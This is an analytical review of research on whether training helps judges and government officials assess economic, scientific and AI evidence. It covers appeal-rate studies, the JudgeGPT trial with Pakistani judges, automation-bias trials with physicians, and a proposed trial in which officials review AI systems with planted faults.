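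Baye and Wright collected 714 decisions published between 1996 and 2006. Federal trial judges made 641 of these, and the other 73 came from administrative law judges, who hear cases inside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). To sort the decisions by difficulty, they searched them for 14 terms, including "econometrics", "regression" and "expert report". They classed the 222 decisions that used at least one term as economically complex and the other 492 as simple. This method is crude, since a judge can mention an economist without weighing any economics. But they also looked through the decisions informally and found that the complex ones consistently involved some expert economic evidence.

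They counted a judge as trained if the judge had already attended a course at George Mason University's Law and Economics Center, which ran the Manne programme. Wright was a professor at George Mason, so he was evaluating his own university's courses. They report that 128 judges in the sample attended, but their summary figures suggest that 128 is the number of decisions by judges who attended at some point, and that only 97 of those decisions came after the training.

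Parties appealed 22.7% of trained judges' decisions and 35.5% of untrained judges' decisions. More than half of this gap comes from the FTC's administrative law judges, none of whom had taken the course. Parties appealed about 92% of their decisions, usually to the commission that had brought the case. Without these judges, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28%. The remaining gap of about five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

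Baye and Wright dealt with this problem by holding other factors constant and separating simple cases from complex ones. The table shows their estimates of how training changed the chance of an appeal, in percentage points. The brackets show approximate 95% intervals calculated from their test statistics.

| Factors held constant | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 (−24 to −1) | −5.3 (−26 to +15) |
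| Year | −10.5 (−23 to +2) | +7.2 (−15 to +29) |
| Year, type of case, type of plaintiff and region | −10.8 (−23 to +2) | +8.8 (−15 to +32) |
| The same, federal trial judges only | −9.5 (−21 to +2) | +8.0 (−13 to +29) |

Baye and Wright conclude that basic training helps judges get the economics right in simple cases but not in complex ones. The estimates for simple cases are all close to ten points, but only the one without controls is statistically significant at the 5% level.

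The result for complex cases is much less certain. Training might have reduced appeals by as much as in simple cases, or it might have increased them considerably. The study gives no evidence that a short course helps in complex cases, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The conclusion is still plausible because of what the courses taught. One instructor described the content as "pretty much straight economics", such as how competitive markets work and how to value future income. That should help a judge decide whether a price-fixing agreement makes sense, but it does not teach a judge to notice that a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others, has left out an important variable. Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in law and economics, thought it unrealistic to expect the average judge to understand every criticism of an econometric study, however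 well the expert explained it. If he was right, a longer course in basic economics would not help much either, and judges would need a course in statistics or an expert of their own.

### Whether an appeal means the judge was wrong

These findings matter only if an appeal is a sign of a bad decision. Baye and Wright defend this assumption by pointing out that antitrust parties usually hire economists, who can tell them whether the judge made a mistake. Appeals are also expensive, so a party should appeal only if it expects to win. The argument is stronger in antitrust than in most fields because the legal question is often also an economic one.

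However, higher courts reversed only about 23% of appealed decisions. A party can sensibly appeal a decision that is probably correct if enough money is at stake. For example, if a company has to pay $500 million in damages, an appeal with a 5% chance of success is worth $25 million on average, far more than the $2 million it might cost. Baye and Wright had no direct measure of the stakes, and some cases that appear unappealed may have settled before a higher court ruled.

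Training could also reduce appeals without reducing errors. By 1990, the centre had taught 67 members of the federal courts of appeals. If the judges hearing an appeal learned the same economics as the trial judge, they are more likely to agree with the ruling, so the losing side has less reason to appeal. The analysis also doesn't account for which side won. If training made judges more favourable to corporate defendants, more of the losers would be private plaintiffs, who may have less money for an appeal.

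Reversals seem to follow the same pattern as appeals. Higher courts reversed 13.6% of the trained judges' appealed decisions, compared with 23.7% for untrained judges. But the trained judges had only three reversals in 22 appeals, and two more would have raised their rate to 22.7%, close to the untrained judges' rate.

Judges also chose whether to attend, so the trained ones may already have been more interested in economics. Baye and Wright checked whether the judge's political party or an advanced degree explained the results, and neither made much difference. Their data also included 31 decisions that judges made before taking the course. These judges are a useful comparison group because they presumably had the same interest in economics but not yet the training. That is too few decisions for a firm answer, but a larger study could use the same comparison.

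Baye and Wright also tested the effect of experience, measured by the number of antitrust opinions a judge had already written. They found no detectable effect on appeals and infer that experience is a poor substitute for training. That inference goes further than the data allow. Most of the judges had written few such opinions or none, so the result is weak evidence of what a judge would learn from hearing antitrust cases every month.

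Ginsburg and Wright (2013) report in *Antitrust Courts* that they had planned a comparison that might have settled the matter. They wanted to compare how far specialist and generalist competition courts around the world relied on economic research, but gave up because too few courts had ruled on the same issues. Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, and Wright still expected specialist judges to deal with antitrust cases faster, but acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence of this for specialist courts in general.

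### Technical degrees and experience in patent cases

Patent law provides more evidence on experience and technical background. In an American patent case, the trial judge decides what the words of the patent cover, a step called claim construction. For example, the judge may have to decide whether "memory" in a computer chip patent includes a kind of storage that its inventors never mentioned. Almost all appeals go to one court, the Federal Circuit, so researchers can compare reversal rates across the country.

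Kimberly Moore found in *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (2001) that the Federal Circuit disagreed with trial judges on about a third of the claims it reviewed. Baye and Wright report that she also found no difference in how often Federal Circuit judges with and without technical backgrounds reversed. Moore compared the judges who reviewed the decisions, so her result doesn't show whether an engineer would have made fewer mistakes as a trial judge. Judges with technical backgrounds could also reverse as often as their colleagues but be right more often. Their training may also be in the wrong field, since a chemistry degree may be of little help with a software patent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that technical knowledge is useless.

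Experience does not seem to reduce reversals either. David Schwartz's *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008) found no evidence that trial judges did better on claim construction after the Federal Circuit had reviewed more of their earlier rulings. One possible reason is that a judge may learn of a mistake two years after making it, and the next case may involve a different technology. Another is that Federal Circuit panels may disagree with each other, which would leave trial judges with no consistent standard to learn.

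*If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em?* (2016), by Mark Lemley and Shawn Miller, found that the Federal Circuit did reverse trial judges less often after they had sat on it temporarily. Lemley and Miller thought this was more likely because appeal judges deferred more to colleagues they had met than because the trial judges had learned from sitting there. If so, reversal rates partly reflect whether judges know each other, which is another reason to be cautious about using them to judge a course.

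Congress tried to build up judges' experience with patent cases through the Patent Pilot Program, a ten-year experiment that began in 2011 in 14 federal districts. Judges could volunteer to hear more patent cases, and colleagues who did not volunteer could pass theirs on. Congress wanted to know whether the volunteers would be reversed less often and finish cases sooner. But the program was not designed to isolate the effect of experience. The volunteers probably already liked patent law, and their colleagues could keep the cases they found easy. Choosing judges by lottery from among the volunteers would have been more informative.

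An AI regulator should therefore not assume that officials will improve just by handling more cases. They are more likely to learn if somebody promptly tells them which decisions were wrong and why. A regulator could give them practice files with known answers and return their results the same afternoon.

### Testing judges on flawed science

Other researchers have avoided the problems with appeals by testing judges directly. They usually start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable scientific testimony out of court. The Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Many states have adopted the same approach.

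*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about these ideas. About nine in ten supported the role *Daubert* gave them. The researchers also asked the judges to explain how they would apply each idea and assessed whether the answers showed a clear understanding.

| Idea the judge had to explain | Judges who clearly understood it |
|---|---|
| General acceptance by experts | 82% |
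| Peer review | 71% |
| Falsifiability (whether a test could prove the theory wrong) | 6% |
| Error rate | 4% |

The judges did well on the two ideas that let them rely on scientists' opinions, and badly on the two that require them to examine the science themselves. The lowest figures may exaggerate the problem, since a judge who gives a clumsy definition over the telephone might still recognise a bad study. The survey is also 25 years old, but almost any dispute about AI evidence will involve the idea of an error rate.

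*The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether judges could recognise a bad study. In it, 144 Florida judges read about a harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about a psychological experiment. Some judges read about a sound experiment, while others read about a version with a serious flaw, such as having no control group to compare the results with.

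Only about 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and the flaws made no detectable difference to their decisions. The judges applied a strict threshold but showed almost no ability to tell sound studies from flawed ones, and they rejected most of both.

Chorn and Kovera (2019) later found a similar result with intelligence tests of varying quality, in *Variations in Reliability and Validity Do Not Influence Judge, Attorney, and Mock Juror Decisions*. The problem is therefore not limited to one set of judges or one kind of flaw. However, judges in both experiments read short summaries, whereas in a real case the other side's lawyer would probably have pointed out that the study had no control group.

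None of these studies tested whether a course would help. Kovera and McAuliff's materials would suit such a trial because the researchers know which version is flawed. Half of the judges could take a science course before reading the case, and the other half afterwards. If the course is good, the judges who took it first should reject more of the flawed studies without rejecting more of the sound ones.

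### Who has to explain AI evidence

The rules of evidence affect how much of this work a judge has to do alone. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires experts who rely on AI to show that their methods are reliable, but it does not clearly apply when someone without expertise presents an AI system's output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button". Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, notes in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

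The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the standards for experts to the machine's output. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

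In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being, and revised it for further study. Under the new draft, a party offering AI evidence would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify its opponent in time for a fair response.

Judges will not have this help soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate and defence interests. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*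 describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

The new draft would change what judges need to learn. For example, suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches a suspect to one in 10,000 photographs of other people. If the police search a million photographs, they should expect about 100 false matches. A judge can learn this calculation on a short course, and can then ask why the police arrested one of those 100 people and not another.

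Suppose the system's maker measured the error rate on well-lit passport photographs, but the police used a blurred image from a street camera at night. A judge with a little training may suspect that the true rate is higher, but only someone who has tested such systems can estimate how much higher. The draft rule would ordinarily require that person to testify. If the defence called its own expert, the judge might have to assess two conflicting explanations, which is difficult for the same reasons as recognising a flawed experiment. A short course can prepare judges to demand an expert, but it is less likely to prepare them for that assessment.

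### A manual to consult when the case arrives

A judge may also have forgotten a course by the time it becomes useful. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* describes a survey that the Federal Judicial Center released in March 2026 about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. Only 15 of the 931 judges surveyed had faced a challenge to evidence as a deepfake, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Most judges who take a course on deepfakes this year may therefore wait a long time to use it. For comparison, American drug inspectors seemed to lose the benefit of practice after about a year.

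A reference book avoids this problem because the judge can open it when the case arrives. On 31 December 2025, the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025). It explains the main scientific fields that appear in court and the issues that parties commonly dispute. This edition adds a guide to computer science and one to AI, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025). The Center sends printed copies of the manual to federal judges.

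The manual suits a judge who already knows what to look up. A judge who doesn't realise that an error rate depends on the photographs used to measure it may never look that up. A short course and a manual work better together, because the course can teach judges to recognise a problem and the manual can give them the details later.

Publicly funded manuals are also open to political pressure. In August 2026 the National Academies withdrew the manual's chapter on climate science, which President Trump and other Republican officials had called biased against fossil fuel companies (Mogensen, *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge’s manual*). After Trump threatened their funding, the Academies also agreed to review how they had produced the chapter (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). Whether or not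 the chapter was biased, its withdrawal shows that judges can lose a chapter for reasons other than a scientific error, and a chapter on AI could meet similar opposition.

### How quickly a course goes out of date

The manual's previous edition came out in 2011, 14 years before the new one. That gap may be tolerable for a guide to statistics, but parts of a guide to AI can become misleading in less than two years.

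What a short course teaches can go out of date, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. A model's score is the share it solves. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after professional developers had checked the problems, and AI companies soon used it widely to advertise their models. A course for officials in 2025 could reasonably have taught that a high score was good evidence of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

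Suppose a model solves 300 of the 500 problems, or 60%, but 100 of the 500 were in its training data and it solved all of those. It solved 200 of the 400 problems that were new to it, or 50%. Faulty marking causes a different error, because it can pass a model that has memorised the expected answer and fail a better one whose correct solution looks different.

An official who had learned to ask whether a model had already seen the test questions, and who had checked the marking, would have known what to worry about with SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's announcement. An official who had learned only that the test was respected would have been worse informed in March 2026 than one who had never heard of it. The same questions matter in court. Some commenters on Rule 707 wanted judges to accept AI evidence without an expert if it was backed by unbiased validation tests. A judge who did so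 would have to know how such tests can go wrong.

Advice on spotting deepfakes probably goes out of date even faster. A course might tell judges to look for odd hands or mismatched lip movements, but the makers of image and video generators work to remove such faults. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, questions whether judges and juries can tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones well enough for the present rules to work. If they can't, a course should spend its time on evidence that doesn't depend on how a recording looks or sounds to a judge, such as who made it and who has had the file since.

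General questions about AI stay useful much longer than details of particular models. The Federal Judicial Center's *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (2023) is a primer by Baker, Hobart and Matthew Mittelsteadt. According to beSpacific, a legal research blog, the primer recommends that every judge be able to answer four questions. One is whether the person deciding the facts understands the AI's strengths, limitations and risks. Another is whether a human, an algorithm or both made the judicial decision. These questions are as relevant now as in 2023, although the models that judges had in mind then are obsolete.

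Such questions are too general to settle a case. A judge who asks whether a system is reliable still needs to know what would count as a good answer, and that often depends on current details. A course could therefore teach the questions once and put the details in a short supplement with a date on every example. Someone would have to revise the supplement perhaps twice a year and tell past students when an example no longer holds. For example, a two-page notice in February 2026 would have been enough to withdraw the advice about SWE-bench Verified.

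## What trials of AI training have found

Most of the evidence on technical training comes from finance, economics, statistics and drug manufacturing, but a few researchers have now run trials of AI courses. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the largest in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They gave Pakistani judges an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and varied what the judges learned about it. Mehmood had also worked on the econometrics trial with Pakistani civil servants, and Ash on the study of economics training for American judges.

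### JudgeGPT and the two courses

JudgeGPT is a chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, a search engine finds the ten best-matching passages in about 128,000 court rulings and 943 statutes and passes them to the model. The answer cites these passages in footnotes, which the judge can open and check.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, to three groups. The groups were unequal in size because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, wanted more of them to receive the targeted course.

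| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work |
| General training with the tool | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| General training only | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course had six 90-minute sessions over three weeks, held on Zoom in the evening. Judges learned what language models do well and badly, and practised legal research, summarising and drafting. They also practised checking answers against the original sources, because these models can invent cases. The general course, also six sessions, covered legal research tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT.

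Ash taught both courses, and both included homework, a final project and a certificate. Differences between the two groups that had the tool should therefore come mainly from what the courses taught. However, the researchers were evaluating their own tool and course.

### How the targeted course changed judges' use of AI

In their first 40 weeks with the tool, judges who had taken the targeted course sent an average of more than 200 prompts, about four times as many as judges who had taken the general course. They logged in nearly 60 times, compared with about 20. The study's overall totals show a larger gap but are less comparable, because most of the targeted group got the tool five to eleven months earlier.

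Some of the extra use was homework, since the targeted course's assignments required AI. But the gap kept widening long after the three weeks of teaching, so not all of it was homework. Both groups with the tool became more supportive of using AI in court by almost exactly the same amount, so the targeted course seems to have changed judges' use of AI more than their opinion of it.

Mehmood and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the judges' conversations by task. On average, about 40% of a judge's conversations were open legal questions, such as what a legal term means. In another 17%, the judge asked JudgeGPT to improve text the judge had written, and in 15%, to write something new. The targeted course moved judges away from open legal questions and towards improving and summarising text. The teacher had warned them that open questions were especially likely to produce invented answers.

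The judges became more selective about when to use AI, which is the trial's best evidence that training affected their judgment about it. But a judge can follow a rule against open questions without being able to recognise a wrong answer. Testing that ability would require showing judges some answers that contain errors and counting how many they caught.

In about 18% of the conversations, judges asked JudgeGPT to decide a case, supply the reasoning or write the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The researchers classified only the prompts, so the figure does not measure how often judges adopted the answers.

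Every judge took one of the two courses, so comparing the courses doesn't show how judges would have used JudgeGPT without any training. The general course may have taught some useful caution, in which case the comparison understates what training can do. Even in the group without JudgeGPT, about 55% of judges said they used some AI system in their work at least once or twice a week.

Use of JudgeGPT has since fallen. In May 2026, 234 of the 1,531 account holders logged in, down from a peak of 692 in March 2025. Judges may have lost interest or moved to newer tools, because the GPT-4 models are now out of date.

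### Whether the courts resolved more cases

Pakistan publishes the number of cases resolved by district, not by judge, so the researchers measured each district's exposure to the trial. They divided the number of judges who took the targeted course in the first wave, in March 2024, by the number working in the district in 2023. A district with 20 judges, four of them in the first wave, had an exposure of 20%. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in cases resolved in districts with higher exposure with the change in districts with lower exposure.

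They estimate that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if every judge took the course. At the median exposure of 20%, the increase would be 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

This estimate combines the effects of the tool and the course. The court records end in December 2024, and neither group on the general course started until February 2025. The comparison therefore can't show how many extra cases resulted from the teaching and how many from having JudgeGPT.

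The size of the effect is also open to doubt. In an average district, with about 20 judges, 1,848 extra cases would mean about 460 more for each of the four trained judges, or 38 a month. Between March and August 2024, when only the first wave had accounts, each account averaged about ten conversations a month. A judge might reuse one draft in many similar cases, but nearly four extra cases per conversation is hard to believe.

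The exposure figures may contain an error. A share of judges cannot exceed 1, but the study's summary table lists an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. If the main analysis used those values, a few extreme districts could have produced most of the result. An analysis that used the number of trained judges instead also found an increase, but the increase was not statistically significant at the 5% level with all the controls included.

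Pakistan's trial courts resolved 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. Even if all 487 judges in the first wave had each resolved 460 more cases, they would account for only about 224,000 of the increase, so most of it had other causes. Those causes could distort the estimate if they had a larger effect in districts with more trained judges. The researchers found no significant differences between higher- and lower-exposure districts before the trial, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

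Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves about $38.50 for every dollar spent on it, because courts would otherwise have to hire more judges to resolve the extra cases. That figure relies on the doubtful estimate of extra cases resolved and leaves out the labour needed to build and maintain the tool. But JudgeGPT cost only $2.73 per account per month to run, so even a much smaller effect could justify keeping it.

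### Whether the rulings were any good

Faster rulings are an improvement only if judges don't make more mistakes, and appeals are a rough measure of mistakes. At median exposure, appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The figure also counts only appeals heard within the district courts, and higher courts may take years to review the same rulings. AI could also discourage appeals by making rulings more persuasive without making them more accurate.

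The researchers measured the quality of written opinions more directly. Judges submitted opinions from before and after the course, and an AI model, GPT-5-mini, compared pairs by the same judge. The model was not told which opinion came first, and it scored each pair from −2 to +2 for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the targeted course, and 42% for those without JudgeGPT.

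To check the scoring, two Pakistani lawyers independently compared 90 of the pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the AI model almost as often, 71% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so opinion quality is hard for both lawyers and the model to score consistently.

The improvement of 17 percentage points is uncertain too. Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 34, and a more cautious test of both groups with the tool did not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect (p = 0.19). Opinions by judges with JudgeGPT also contained more AI-written text, which another AI model may prefer. This is less worrying because the lawyers agreed with the model. However, neither the lawyers nor the model checked whether the right side had won, and a clear, well-organised opinion can still reach the wrong result.

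JudgeGPT also tells us little about AI oversight because the judges were using AI, not assessing it.

### Doctors who followed faulty advice

A course on AI might still help officials if it protects them from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The closest trials come from medicine, where researchers can plant an error and see whether a doctor notices it.

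*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice if they wanted. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

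The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with partly faulty advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 20. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

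Bad advice therefore still affected these doctors after twenty hours of training. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced automation bias. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points instead of 14, the course halved the loss. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 of its participants had also taken AI training.

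The 14-point gap may also overstate the harm from the erroneous advice. The comparison group received correct advice on every case, which may have raised its scores. Part of the gap would then come from the other group missing that help on three cases. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap the errors caused.

### Experience, citations and explanations

Professional experience seems to give some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

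| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well with good advice, so testing them only with a working system would have shown hardly any difference. With bad advice, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. Their advantage came from knowing how to read mammograms, which a short course on AI does not teach.

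Knowledge of the subject also helped in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions, though some of the participants who were wrong would have been wrong without the AI too.

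Teaching people to look for sources may not be enough to prevent them from accepting wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with 70.8% accuracy on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help, so a course that taught them to ignore the model would have removed that gain. But they were much more likely to accept the model's advice, right or wrong, when they thought a cited source supported it.

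| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected their own mistake after good advice | 34% | 77% |
| Gave up a correct answer after bad advice | 8% | 65% |
| d' | 0.99 | 0.35 |

The last row uses the first as the hit rate and the second as the false alarm rate. It suggests that citations lowered the physicians' threshold for accepting advice and made them worse at telling good advice from bad. The calculation is rough because the two rates come from different answers. The physicians also decided for themselves whether a source supported the advice, and those who already believed the advice may have been more likely to say that it did.

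With tools like JudgeGPT, which cites real rulings, a judge who opens the footnote will discover an invented case but may still accept a real one that does not support the conclusion. Training would have to teach judges to check what the ruling decided, as well as whether it exists.

Explaining an algorithm does not necessarily help either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people received an explanation of how an algorithm worked and used it for several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations. This preparation resembles a brief awareness course, though a longer one with practice and feedback might do better.

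### Ben Green's argument

These results support a wider argument by Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School. In 2022 he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without making them safe.

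Overseers also tend to have many cases and little time, as Green points out in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A benefits officer who reviews 60 recommendations in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the officer will find a mistake about once every two days at best, and may reasonably start approving recommendations without much checking. A course that teaches the officer to recognize mistakes does not give them more time to check each case.

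In the experiments, the AI advice was wrong on half of the cases for the affected physicians in Pakistan and on 30% of the later mammograms. Such frequent errors should make people suspicious, so overseers of a more accurate system might be even less watchful, though they would also have fewer mistakes to miss.

Green's first claim is probably too strong if it means that people can never learn to oversee an algorithm. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the inexperienced ones, so some of the failure comes from a lack of skill. Few of the experiments compare trained people with untrained ones, so they can't show that training would fail, but they give governments good reason not to assume that it works.

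People also make the opposite mistake and ignore useful advice. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They find that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. There is little evidence on when overriding makes decisions better or worse.

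The tools are useful but far from reliable. In one review of bail tools, the standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and one who does not, a tool with that accuracy gives the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge who always follows such a tool will make many mistakes, but a course that only warned judges about automation bias could lead them to ignore the tool more often, which would waste some information.

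Green's argument also applies more to a benefits officer checking individual decisions than to an official deciding whether to buy the system. The officer has to catch mistakes within minutes, while the official may have weeks and can demand tests. If officers often miss the system's errors, the decision to buy it becomes more important, because the official cannot count on officers to catch those errors later.

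Walter (2023) concludes that governments should rely on human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. A procurement officer could apply this by asking a supplier how many planted errors its users caught in a trial. An official could learn to ask that on a short course, without needing to be good at catching the errors themselves.

### Trials with government officials

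Few trials have taught government officials about AI. In *Training Policymakers in AI*, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (October 2021) registered a randomised trial of a workshop for Pakistani policymakers called "AI for Policy". They planned to assign books by lottery, as in the econometrics trial, and to measure policy outcomes using government records. In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) describe randomly assigning "elite bureaucrats" in Pakistan to AI training.

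Naseer also lists a registered trial on the "ripple effect" of AI training on policymakers and citizens, with "unintended consequences" in its subtitle. A course could, for example, make officials too enthusiastic about AI as easily as too suspicious of it.

Policy outcomes could show whether a course changed officials' decisions, but not necessarily whether the officials had become better at overseeing AI.

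Other research with officials measures productivity. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District, with classes in a computer lab and a four-hour unit on AI, and reports productivity gains in two government cases. The course rightly teaches that AI is an assistant and that the public servant remains responsible, but a person can accept responsibility for a system's mistakes without being able to find them.

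### The test that is missing

The most direct test of oversight training would be to give officials AI systems with known faults and score their assessments. A brief search found no such study, so there appears to be no direct evidence on whether courses achieve their main purpose, which is to make officials better at judging AI systems.

Such a trial would not be especially difficult. Researchers could assign 200 officials by lottery to take a course either before or after a test. In the test, each official would review ten files on AI systems, five of them with a planted fault. For example, a developer might have tested a fraud detector only on claims written in English, or tested a model on questions from its training data. Independent experts would first confirm that the faults were serious and that the other five files were sound.

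With 100 officials in each group, each group would make 500 judgments of faulty systems. If trained officials caught 60% of the faults and untrained ones 50%, the difference would be about three times its standard error. The true ratio would be somewhat smaller because answers by the same official tend to be alike, but a trial of this size could probably detect a gain of ten points. Judgments of the five files without faults would show whether the trained officials had only become stricter.

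The same trial could test for automation bias by giving half of each group an AI assistant that wrongly approves some of the faulty systems. Officials will probably use AI assistants to read long technical files, so the test would be realistic. It would also include the untrained group that the trial with Pakistani physicians lacked.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. An agency could adapt this format by replacing the medical cases with supplier documents, randomly choosing which officials take the course first, and comparing the two groups' answers.
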